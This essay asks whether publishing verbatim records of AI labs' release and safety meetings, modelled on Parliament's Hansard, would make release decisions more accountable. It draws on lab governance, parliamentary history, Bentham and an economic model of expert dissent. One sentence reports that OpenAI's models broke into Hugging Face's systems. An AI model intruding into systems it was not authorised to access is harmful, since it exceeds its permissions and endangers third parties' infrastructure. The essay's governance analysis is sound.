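# Verbatim Public Records of AI Safety Meetings: Would a Hansard for Labs Make Release Decisions More Accountable?

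## How labs decide on releases, and what a verbatim public record would add

Hansard is the published record of debate in the UK Parliament. It gives what each named member said nearly word for word, with light editing. A Hansard for AI labs would do the same for meetings where a company decides whether to release a new AI model, delay it or restrict who can use it. It would matter most at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. None of them appears to have tried this, so evidence on whether it would make their decisions more accountable has to come mainly from parliaments, central banks and safety regulators, along with internal lab papers that have become public.

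When a lab releases a model, it announces the decision and publishes some reasons, but outsiders can't see the debate behind it, including who thought the tests were inadequate, what other options people raised, and which objections were answered. A verbatim public record is meant to fill that gap. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI in backroom meetings without political accountability. Austin was writing mainly about the companies' dealings with the White House, but release meetings are just as closed.

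Publishing a verbatim record of a safety meeting may not make release decisions more accountable. People who know they are on the record can settle the matter beforehand, in a private call or chat thread, and use the meeting to read out the result. How much that matters depends partly on who in the lab makes the decision, and when.

### The steps at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, and any AI agent meant only for its own staff that is a large step up in capability. The framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new route.

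Staff begin with automated tests that serve as proxies for these capabilities. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. If the model needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report describing the ways severe harm could occur, which protections exist, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions.

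The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", to use the framework's term.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, sits above the chief executive. It gets its current powers from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, signed in October 2025 as the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). The committee has an effective approval right over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can require protective measures,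 including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In these matters, its members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he may observe the corporation's board meetings.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, highlighted Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for information or data before its final review had caused a delay. He also said that nobody had pushed back. The models involved, the dates and the committee's concerns are not public. The group also pointed out that OpenAI has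 not published the contract language that defines "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right reaches.

Some of the paperwork does not yet reflect these arrangements. As Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026, the April 2025 framework predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the older document for details of who decides.

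### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. It is fairly clear, then, who picks the board, but the prospectus is much less clear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question.

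The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. Under that version, the trustees heard about a model's release in advance and had power over the directors, but they had no vote on whether to release it. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

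Google DeepMind is part of Google, and its Frontier Safety Framework has relied on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached a warning threshold would trigger a response plan, which corporate governance bodies would review and approve. The framework gave three councils as examples, two within Google DeepMind and one at Google. An outsider could not tell from this which council would review a given case, or whether any of them could stop a launch that senior management wanted.

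*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists accountability among the elements these policies share. According to METR, the labs state that they intend to set up internal and external oversight. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether that oversight works. OpenAI's structure is the best documented of the three, but Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well the company is governed because the law requires it to make so little public.

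### What the labs publish now

Four kinds of document reach the public.

| Document | Contents | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risks the lab tracks, thresholds, who recommends and who decides | How the procedure ran in any actual case |
| System card | Tests, results and safeguards for one model, published at launch | Objections to the launch, and models the lab held back |
| Risk report or model report | The lab's grounds for judging the remaining risk acceptable | How many people inside disagreed, and which options they lost |
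| Announcement | One decision and its official reasons | Who argued for what |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish a transparency report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Their assessments of the risks from using models internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead.

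For major deployments, OpenAI has promised to publish the scope and results of its tests, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other context about the model that was decisive, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group asks for another month of testing, but the chief executive judges the remaining risk acceptable and launches anyway. OpenAI would have to publish the company's reasoning, but the framework doesn't require it to mention that the group had asked for more testing. The system card could be the same as if the group had recommended the launch without dissent.

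Labs publish system cards when they release models, so a decision to hold a model back produces no card. This may be why the two formal delays at OpenAI became public through court testimony.

An example from August 2026 suggests how much a lab will volunteer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had slowed down for two reasons. Its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The post also said that the new monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. On 1 September, OpenAI's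 *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

The post gives more information than most companies would about a product they had not yet launched. It still leaves out who made the decision, why the pause lasted two weeks rather than two months, whether anyone argued against pausing at all, and whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the pause or only heard about it.

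Much of the missing material probably exists in writing. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation. Under its newer framework, OpenAI also records why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. A lab that follows rules like these already keeps something like minutes, which summarize what a meeting decided and sometimes why. A verbatim record would add who raised a doubt, how firmly, what answer they got, and which points the group dropped.

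### What accountability asks for

Most writers on accountability now start from the definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a regulator, a court, a board, a parliament or the voters. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

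A verbatim record would let outsiders compare the reasons a company gave the public with the reasons its people gave one another. It would perhaps be more useful for questioning the company, because outsiders who cannot see inside it have to guess what to ask. Ajeya Cotra (2026) described this difficulty in *Total research transparency would be nice*, drawing on her work at METR, which had sent several labs a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of AI. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not ask the labs to describe their training process in detail or look for problems that nobody had thought of. Someone who read in a verbatim record that a safety committee member wanted another month of tests could start by asking why.

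Judgement and consequences have to come from a body with authority, because readers of a transcript can form opinions but cannot halt a release or fine anyone. OpenAI answers to bodies with such powers. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, senior people from the corporation must be available to meet that office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. A transcript might help the office ask sharper questions at those meetings. Under SB 53, the attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as O'Melveny notes.

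An early dispute under that law suggests how much a record would help. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As Fortune (2026) reported, the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A record of the release meeting would show whether anyone there had noticed the ambiguity. But the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, also said the law requires only that a company adopt a voluntary safety plan of its own choosing, communicate honestly about it and follow it. If that is right, a transcript could expose a false statement or a broken promise. It could also show executives knowingly accepting a large risk, but no penalty would follow as long as their own plan allowed it.

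### The choices in any such record

To turn the idea of publishing the meetings into a proposal, someone would have to settle at least five questions. The answers could make it a strong measure or an ineffective one.

The first question is which meetings to record. At OpenAI the candidates are the Safety Advisory Group's review, any discussion the chief executive holds before deciding, and the Safety and Security Committee's final review. Kolter's testimony suggests that recording only the final review, the most formal of the three, would be a poor choice. By his account, there were two formal requests for delay, but questions asked before the final review delayed models many other times. A transcript of the final review alone would miss most of that questioning. The published procedure also doesn't require the chief executive to decide in a meeting, so there may be no discussion to record.

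A record limited to public releases would miss earlier decisions. Labs use powerful models internally before they sell them, and OpenAI's August pause concerned training, well before any launch.

Hansard is "substantially verbatim", so an editor can remove repetitions and obvious slips without altering the meaning. Minutes are shorter and safer, but whoever drafts them chooses what counts as a reason. The difference may be large for a technical committee, because a phrase like "the group discussed the limits of the evaluation" could cover a passing remark or an hour of serious alarm.

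If the record named speakers, readers could follow one person's view from meeting to meeting and see whether the doubters turned out to be right. Names would also expose the speakers. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on leadership for reappointment each year, and leadership presumably already knows who objected to what. Publication would let colleagues, investors, journalists and future employers know too. Leaving out the names would protect speakers only a little, because in a small group of specialists one remark about virology may identify the speaker.

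Who can use a record depends on the publication lag, the time between the meeting and the record's publication. A regulator or customer can act on a transcript published within weeks, while the model is still in service, but one published years later is useful mainly to historians and people designing the next set of rules. The need to protect commercial secrets and details of security flaws favours a longer lag, but the field moves so fast that a model may be obsolete before a cautious publisher releases the record.

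Finally, some redactions are unavoidable, because a discussion of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon should not go online in full. The companies currently control redactions. Cotra recounted that the labs' answers to METR's questionnaire passed through lawyers and communications staff and came back as "a Very Official Response", and the labs could then redact what METR published. Lawyers could not redraft a verbatim record this way, but they could black out parts of it and coach the speakers beforehand. An outside redactor, such as a regulator or an independent reviewer, would be more credible but would need to see the full text, which the labs may resist more than publication itself.

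### Where the idea stands among existing proposals

People inside and outside the labs have put forward several schemes for greater openness. They differ in how far into a company they reach.

The most modest proposal, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), called for a law that would apply only to the largest developers. Each would have to publish its safety framework, certify that it was complying, and publish a system card for every model at deployment, with redactions for sensitive material. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported it. Anthropic presented this as a deliberately light interim step for a period when evaluation methods go out of date within months.

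Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wanted labs to publish their reasoning too. They had disagreed about an earlier Californian bill and wrote down what they could agree on in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). One of the four measures was that labs should publish their safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Under the proposal, the public and the scientific community would read the safety cases, with redactions, and offer criticism, but no regulator would have to approve them. Kokotajlo and Ball argued that the labs all say society should settle AI policy by deliberation,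 and that people cannot deliberate if they have no idea what the labs are building.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards the method. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Even a complete safety case would differ from a record of deliberation, because its purpose is to argue that the system is safe enough. A good one deals with objections, but it need not reveal, for example, that three of its seven reviewers were unconvinced.

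Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk of verifying safety cases, because labs' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She thought the field first needed far more concrete evidence. She asked labs to publish much more of it, and outside investigators to share as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers could form their own views. This, she wrote, would let competitors learn from one another's safety methods, which is hard to do in private for legal and social reasons. It would also let scientists with no stake in moving fast join the discussion, and let outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

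If the evidence is public, as in her argument, anyone can judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing what a committee said about it. Public evidence is less useful for judging the people deciding: whether they understood the evidence, what they traded against it, and whether they overrode their own advisers. Cotra's third benefit also concerns the conduct of those who judge risk, as well as the risk itself. A Hansard would address these questions about conduct, and a lab could publish one without publishing the evidence, or the evidence without a Hansard.

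The most radical scheme is "total research transparency", part of a plan that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI together. As Cotra summarised it, to a first approximation, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment that a lab's own researchers can run. The trained models themselves would stay secure. She found the idea attractive but very hard to achieve, since it would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. The scheme would let outsiders inspect an experiment that worried a safety team, but it has no specific provision for opening the meeting at which executives decided how seriously to take the result.

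Nobody appears to have published a proposal for labs to release transcripts or detailed minutes of the meetings where they decide on releases. In online discussions about lab governance, people have suggested that executives, employees and board members blog regularly about safety policy, including their disagreements. That would make dissent public, but in statements written for the purpose. The closest request to a named company is probably from Not For Private Gain, which asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its Safety and Security Committee had required protective measures or had halted or delayed models. OpenAI could meet that request with a list of dates and short explanations, without publishing any of the discussion.

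## How parliamentary debate came to be published, and what Hansard records

A list of OpenAI's delays with short explanations would resemble the "Votes and Proceedings" that the House of Commons decided to print in 1680. UK Parliament's *Hansard (Official Report)* describes these as containing the House's orders and resolutions, with brief entries for petitions and papers. Readers could learn what the House had decided, but not what anyone had said. The Commons did not set up its own report of speeches until 1909, and for much of the time in between it punished people who published them.

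### The ban and the printers

Members had serious reasons for secrecy. According to *The History of Hansard* (Vice and Farrell), Parliament at first wanted to protect its members from the monarch's anger, and after the execution of Charles I it wanted to keep its debates from the population. *Investigating colloquialization in the British parliamentary record* (Hiltunen, Räikkönen and Tyrkkö, 2020) adds that privacy was supposed to free members from public influence and make controversial subjects easier to discuss, and that members feared being misquoted. An AI company could give most of these reasons today for keeping its safety meetings private.

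The ban did not stop people reporting debates, but it made the reports worse by keeping out those who might have quoted speakers accurately. In 1732 Edward Cave began printing speeches in *The Gentleman's Magazine*. Robert Walpole, the prime minister, complained with good reason that reporters had made him say the reverse of what he meant, and in 1738 the Commons resolved that any account of its proceedings was "a notorious breach of the privilege" of the House, an offence the House itself could punish. Cave's magazine then presented the debates as news from Lilliput, with the names lightly disguised. For three years Samuel Johnson, later famous for his dictionary, wrote all the speeches from other people's scanty notes, and he said he had been inside the chamber only once. Years later, a dinner guest praised a speech by William Pitt the Elder as better than anything by Demosthenes, and Johnson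 replied that he had written it himself in a garret.

The Commons lost control over the reporting of its debates in 1771. The campaigns of John Wilkes, a radical member, had made the public keener for parliamentary news, and several London newspapers were printing summaries of debates. The House summoned some of the printers and ordered their arrest when they failed to appear, but magistrates in the City of London refused to allow it. Two of those magistrates were also members of the Commons, which sent them to the Tower of London. Lord Lexden's review of Vice and Farrell's history says a crowd pulled the prime minister, Lord North, out of his carriage and tore up his hat for souvenirs. Members still voted by 202 to 39 to imprison the second magistrate, the Lord Mayor. He left the Tower to wild celebrations six weeks later, when the session ended, and Parliament gave up enforcing its ban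 on publishing debates.

It did not repeal the ban or do much to help reporters, who could not take notes in the Commons until 1783, or in the Lords until decades later. William "Memory" Woodfall used to stand in the Lords until the sitting ended, then go home and write down what he could remember.

Parliament allowed its debates to be published because outsiders forced it to, not because it had decided that publication was a good idea. The outsiders had printing presses, paying readers and a city government willing to shield them from arrest.

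### Members start to want a better record

William Cobbett, a radical journalist, began publishing his *Parliamentary Debates* as a separate series in 1804, starting with the session of November 1803. He compiled it mainly from newspapers and employed no reporters. He went bankrupt after being imprisoned and fined for criticising the flogging of militiamen, and in 1812 sold the series to his printer, Thomas Curson Hansard. One picture caption in Vice and Farrell's history dates the sale to 1810, but another dates the end of Cobbett's publishing to 1812. *Speech in the British Hansard* (Alexander, 2023) confirms the later date, listing Cobbett as the volumes' editor up to March 1812 and Hansard from May.

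For most of the century the series remained a private business, and its accuracy depended partly on the politicians. Hansard and the son of the same name who succeeded him sent speeches to members for correction, and about three-quarters came back. Some members did far more than correct them. According to UK Parliament's *Official report*, one newspaper complained in 1853 that many sent in compositions that were no more the speech they had given than "a Welsh ballad". When a committee asked the younger Hansard in 1878 whether he might print what a member ought to have said, he answered that this "would not be a very great evil".

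From 1828 to 1841, a rival to Hansard called *The Mirror of Parliament* published a better record. It employed shorthand writers, including the young Charles Dickens, and printed speeches in the first person, often at greater length. It closed because it cost too much to produce. Readers would pay for the exciting debates but not for everything, so newspaper reporters skipped dull business and left before the late sittings ended. Hansard copied from the newspapers and had the same gaps.

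By the 1870s, members themselves were pressing for fuller reports. Charles Hanbury-Tracy told the Commons in 1877 that "our records ought to contain not only the sensational but also the dry discussions". He also mentioned a prominent colleague who had spent two hours correcting a one-hour speech. That December the government granted the publisher, Hansard, £3,000 a year, and Hansard hired reporters to cover four kinds of business that newspapers neglected, including debates after midnight and the detailed committee work on bills. In a safety meeting, the dry discussions would probably matter most, because a regulator might learn more from twenty minutes on why a test had used the wrong version of the model than from the row between executives that a newspaper would want to report.

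The grant did not end the other complaint, unequal treatment. Hansard reported ministers and other leading figures in full and in the first person, and summarised almost everyone else. After the family sold the business in 1888, it passed through a series of contractors, whose contract let them cut a speech to a third of its length. In 1907 a Commons committee recommended that the House employ its own reporters, print every member's speech in the first person and limit revisions to small, obvious errors. The House took over in January 1909 with 11 shorthand writers, by UK Parliament's count, which seems to include the editor.

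Members had by then come round to publication because they wanted to appear in the record fully and on equal terms. In *Curating the record*, Edwards (2023) gave a less flattering account, arguing that politicians who established an in-house Hansard were trying to control the narrative rather than leave it to the whims of the press. The younger Hansard told a committee in 1888 that he no longer favoured an official report, because the public had to see that the record was independent of members. The Commons went ahead anyway, but newspaper reporters stayed in the gallery above the chamber, where they could hear the debates and notice errors in the official version. A lab that employed its own transcribers would have no outside reporters in the room to check their work.

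### Who can sue

Publishing people's exact words carries a legal risk that a bland summary mostly avoids. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 stops courts from questioning what Members of Parliament say in parliamentary proceedings, so nobody can sue them for defamation over a speech in the chamber. Printers who published those speeches had less protection.

The test case involved a different branch of the Hansard family, which printed official papers for the Commons. A publisher named Stockdale sued Luke Graves Hansard for libel over a passage in one of those papers. The House backed its printer, but in *Stockdale v Hansard* (1839) the court held that an order from the Commons was no defence. Vice and Farrell write that Hansard's anxieties lasted until the Parliamentary Papers Act 1840. Under the Act, anyone sued for publishing a paper authorised by either House can have the case stopped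 by producing a certificate of that authorisation. People who print only an extract have a weaker defence, qualified privilege, and must show that they acted in good faith and without malice.

By then, newspapers had been printing debates for decades without legal protection, at their own risk. Legal protection made official publication safe, and Parliament could grant it because Parliament makes the law.

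A lab's transcript would have no legal protection equivalent to Article 9 or the 1840 Act. An engineer might say in a release meeting that a rival faked its safety tests, or that a named customer is using the model for fraud. If the lab published the remark and it was wrong, the rival or the customer could sue both the company and the engineer. Even accurate remarks could be used against the company. Lawyers for anyone the model later harmed could cite "Somebody is going to get hurt" as evidence, and shareholders could compare the transcript with what the company had told investors. Courts can already order companies to hand over internal documents, but usually only after somebody has sued and argued for access. A published transcript would give claimants the material before they sued. The company might also lose the confidentiality of any legal advice it published.

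A legislature could pass a law to protect such records, though copying Article 9 in full would be a mistake. Members of Parliament who cannot be sued over a speech still have to face the voters, whereas the courts are among the few bodies that can hold a company accountable for a bad decision. A narrower law would make more sense, covering libel claims by third parties over an honest transcript and leaving the company fully liable for releasing a dangerous model. Company lawyers would still dislike it, since the transcript would remain available as evidence.

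### What the reporters change

The 1907 committee took the "substantially verbatim" rule from an earlier inquiry, and Hansard still follows it. Reporters may tidy a speech, but the rule requires a report that "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". Other parliaments have adopted similar wording, including the Parliament of Western Australia in *What is Hansard*.

In practice the rule leaves much to judgement. Alexander, a linguist at the University of Glasgow, has occasionally shadowed the reporters and describes the changes they tend to make.

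| What happens in the chamber | What the reporters usually do |
|---|---|
| A member says "very very" or "I mean" | Cut the surplus words |
| A member says "give an assurance to" | Print "assure" |
| A member uses the wrong form of address | Correct it silently |
| A member says "I think" out of habit | Cut it, unless it expresses real uncertainty |
| A member repeats a phrase to make a point | Keep the repetition |
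| Someone interrupts | Print it only if the speaker responds |

Linguists have checked Hansard's printed text against recordings. Alexander summarises two of the best-known comparisons, by Stef Slembrouck in 1992 and Sandra Mollin in 2007. They found that hesitations, repetition, contractions and the future with "going to" tend to disappear, as do, often, intensifying adverbs such as "really" and "extremely". Cribb and Rochford's *The Transcription and Representation of Spoken Political Discourse* (2018) compared Hansard with footage of the weekly questions to the prime minister. It accepted that Hansard does what it claims to do, but found that some transcription was imprecise and interruptions were mostly missing. In Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests* (2018), Rochford pointed out that unrecorded shouts of agreement or dismay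 can subtly alter the meaning of what someone has said.

These losses matter little for most political purposes. Alexander judges that the report has been highly accurate on content since 1909, and anyone who wants to know what a minister promised can rely on it.

A safety meeting is a harder case because much of the discussion is about how sure people are. Cutting "I think" from "I think the safeguards will hold" turns a guess into an assurance. Parliament's reporters try to keep an "I think" that expresses real doubt, and Alexander notes that they sometimes consult colleagues about it. An editor who didn't know the field could easily get it wrong, and changing "I'm really worried" to "I am worried" would lose some of the speaker's emphasis. A lab's record should probably be stricter than Hansard and keep every hedge and intensifier, even if it reads badly.

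A lab's record would also need a rule on corrections by speakers. In 1929 a member accused a minister of changing Hansard from what he had said to what he ought to have said. Another member protested that he had asked follow-up questions about the minister's original figures, and that the new figures made those questions look "positively ridiculous". The Speaker, who chairs the House, ruled that members could correct errors, fix their grammar and restore words that the reporters had not heard. From 1889 until the early twentieth century, the publishers had used an asterisk to mark every speech that a member had revised. A lab could easily do the same, or print both versions.

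### Bentham's case for publicity

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic argument for publishing debates in *An Essay on Political Tactics*, dated 1791 in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*. He was writing about the British Parliament and the new National Assembly in France. He argued that people with political power are constantly tempted to abuse it, and that public scrutiny is the steadiest check on them. He also expected that people would more readily accept a decision if they had seen the arguments for it, that voters could choose their representatives knowing how they had behaved, and that the assembly would hear from outsiders who knew things its members did not.

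Bentham took seriously the objection that the public judges difficult questions poorly. He answered that people will judge their rulers anyway, and that withholding information only makes them judge badly. The Johnson episode supports him, since readers who couldn't get the real speeches read invented ones.

He wanted the assembly to publish each motion, the arguments on both sides, each member's vote, and the evidence members had relied on. Shorthand writers would take down the speeches. He also wanted unofficial reports to circulate alongside the official one, partly to keep the official reporters honest.

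Bentham would let an assembly suspend publicity where it would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people, or punish guilty people too severely. He felt strongly about the harm that exposure could do to private individuals. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*, an article in *Political Theory*, discusses his design for a residence where unmarried pregnant women could live hidden from public view.

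The first of these exceptions would cover much of what a lab might want to black out, such as instructions for making a pathogen or the weak points in the security around a model. The second would protect an employee's private affairs. Neither would let a lab black out something just because it was embarrassing. It is harder to say how commercial secrets should be treated, because Bentham had governments in mind. "Secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy," he wrote, and so should not be the system "of a regular government". His argument extends to a private company only if the company exercises something like public power. An ordinary manufacturer mostly doesn't, since people who dislike the product can refuse to buy it. But a lab that releases a model that could help someone attack a power grid imposes a risk on people who never agreed to be its customers, so Bentham's reasoning seems to apply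 fairly well to that kind of decision.

### A legislature and a company

Even if the argument carries over, Hansard's success may not, because some of its value comes from features of Parliament that a company lacks.

Opposition politicians have used Hansard to confront members with their own earlier words since at least the middle of the nineteenth century, when politicians had a verb for it, "to Hansardize". Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026) records a recent example from 22 April 2026. The prime minister had said that day that a senior official, Sir Olly Robbins, had been clear in his evidence that nobody pressed him to make a certain appointment. A member challenged this by quoting the transcript of Robbins's evidence to a committee, giving the question number, where Robbins described "constant pressure" on his office.

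That exchange depended on an accurate transcript and on a rival who had a motive to search it and the right to speak in front of the prime minister's colleagues. People in a release meeting work for one firm, and many may own shares in it. Journalists and watchdog groups could search a lab's transcripts for contradictions, but they can't demand an answer at the next meeting. A regulator with the power to summon executives could come closer to filling the rival's role.

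Members of Parliament also have more job security than lab employees. Voters choose them, and a prime minister cannot dismiss them from the House. A member who criticizes the government on the record may lose a promotion but gain support at home, which helps explain why backbenchers of the 1870s wanted fuller reports of what they said. A safety researcher who criticizes a launch on the record has no voters to please and could be fired for it. Some researchers might still welcome a transcript as proof that they had warned of the danger if the model later caused harm, but employees as a group probably would not campaign for one as members did.

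Parliament's debates were partly open even under the ban, which also helped the outsiders who first pushed to publish them. Cave got his people in through the doorkeepers, and Woodfall could stand and listen. Outsiders can't walk into a lab's release meeting, so a record of one would have to come from the company itself, a leak, or a law.

Other benefits don't depend on an opposition or voters. An executive misquoted by a leaker would be in Walpole's position, and could use an authorised transcript to prove what was said. Accident investigators could find out what people knew at the time and who had raised doubts. A lab's staff could look up why they had accepted a risk a year earlier. These benefits require an accurate record and someone to read it, but the speakers can be employees rather than politicians.

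Members speak in the chamber knowing that the public will read their words, and Hansard doesn't cover private committee deliberation or the deals that party managers strike beforehand. A lab's release meeting looks more like the cabinet than the Commons, because in cabinet a small group chosen by the person in charge settles what the government will do. Britain publishes no verbatim record of cabinet meetings. Officials take minutes, which the National Archives normally opens to the public after about 20 years.

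## Models and laboratory experiments on committees whose words are published

Cabinet ministers would probably talk differently if a verbatim record of their meetings came out the following week, and so would the people in a lab's release meeting. Being on record might make them prepare better and argue more carefully (the discipline effect). It might also make them avoid dissent or unusual views that could harm their reputation (the conformity effect). Economists who study expert committees have concentrated on conformity, using formal models and experiments on students. Psychologists have paid more attention to when having to explain yourself improves your thinking.

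An early result in economics favoured openness. In 1979 Bengt Holmström proved that when an employer's problem is getting a worker to make an effort, extra information about the worker never hurts the employer. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked whether the same holds for experts, who are paid for their judgement. Experts have what economists call career concerns, meaning that their future pay and standing depend on how able others think they are. An expert who works hard and reaches a sound opinion might still state a different one because it will make her look cleverer.

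### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A lab is about to release an AI model, and everybody agrees beforehand that it has a 0.3 chance of being unsafe. Half of all experts are able and always read the evidence correctly, while the other half guess at even odds. No expert knows which kind she is. One expert studies the test results and sees a warning sign. She cares only about her reputation, which is the probability that readers of the transcript assign to her being able. It starts at 0.5, and the readers assume that experts report what they see.

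Suppose first that readers never learn whether the AI model is safe, so they can judge the expert only by her words. Of 1,000 such experts, each assessing a different AI model, 500 are able and 500 guess. Because 30% of the AI models are unsafe, 150 of the able experts will say "unsafe" and 350 will say "safe". The guessers will split evenly, 250 each way. The probability that an expert is able is therefore 150/400, or 0.375, if she says "unsafe", and 350/600, or 0.583, if she says "safe". Our expert will seem more likely to be able if she keeps quiet about the warning sign.

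Now suppose the truth does come out. All 500 able experts are right, along with 250 of the guessers, so the readers give anyone who was right a 500/750 chance of being able, or 0.667. Anyone who was wrong must be a guesser and gets zero. Our expert has to work out how likely her warning is to be correct. She is one of 400 people who saw a warning sign. The 150 able ones are all right, and so are 75 of the 250 guessers, since 30% of their AI models happen to be unsafe. That makes 225 out of 400, or 0.5625. If she says "unsafe", she can expect 0.5625 × 0.667 = 0.375. If she says "safe", she can expect 0.4375 × 0.667 = 0.292, so this time she speaks up.

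| | She says "unsafe" | She says "safe" | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth never comes out | 0.375 | 0.583 | Stay quiet |
| The truth comes out | 0.375 | 0.292 | Speak |

Speaking up has the same payoff in both rows, but hiding a warning does not. If nobody ever checks, an expert who hides a warning has the same good reputation as colleagues who honestly saw nothing wrong. Readers would eventually realize this, but once every expert says "safe" regardless of the evidence, the transcript still teaches them nothing about the AI model or the experts.

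With these numbers, she speaks as long as she thinks the truth has at least a 71% chance of emerging, which is quite a demanding condition.

It is especially demanding for release decisions, because if the lab withholds an AI model, people may never learn whether the warning was right. If the lab heeds our expert and cancels the launch, her reputation falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and stays there. If the lab had ignored her and a disaster had followed, her reputation would have risen to 0.667.

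Withholding alone doesn't silence her. If her word decides the matter and any launch would soon expose a mistake, a false "safe" is still worth only 0.292, and she still gives the warning. She goes quiet if she expects her colleagues to hold the AI model back whatever she says, because nobody will then test her "safe". She also goes quiet if the harm from a launch would be slow, rare or hard to trace. A lab might not learn for years, or ever, that its product had helped someone build a weapon. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, call settings where the truth stays hidden even after the decision "inconclusive environments". Much AI safety work seems to fit that description.

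The expert in this example is under pressure to say what readers already expect, which needn't favour a launch. If readers thought 70% of AI models were unsafe, the same calculation would lead an expert who had found nothing wrong to raise an alarm.

### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

Prat's paper distinguishes between knowing what an expert did and knowing how it turned out. It helps to know the results, because the expert is then rewarded for being right, but information about the choice itself can do damage even when everyone later learns the truth.

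Prat gives an example with two equally likely situations, A and B. Half of the experts are able and half are weak. An able expert always recognises A but has to guess in B, and a weak expert guesses in both. Thinking the situation is A is therefore a sign of ability, since 60% of the experts who think so are able, compared with a third of those who think it is B.

If the employer can see whether the expert chose A or B, an expert who chooses A gets a reputation of 2/3 if the situation was A and 1/2 if it was B. An expert who chooses B gets zero if the situation was A and 1/2 if it was B. Choosing A is never worse, so every expert chooses it, and they are right half the time. If the employer sees only whether the decision succeeded, experts do best by following their own evidence, and they are right five times in eight. The employer also learns something about which experts are able, which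 she can't do when they all choose A.

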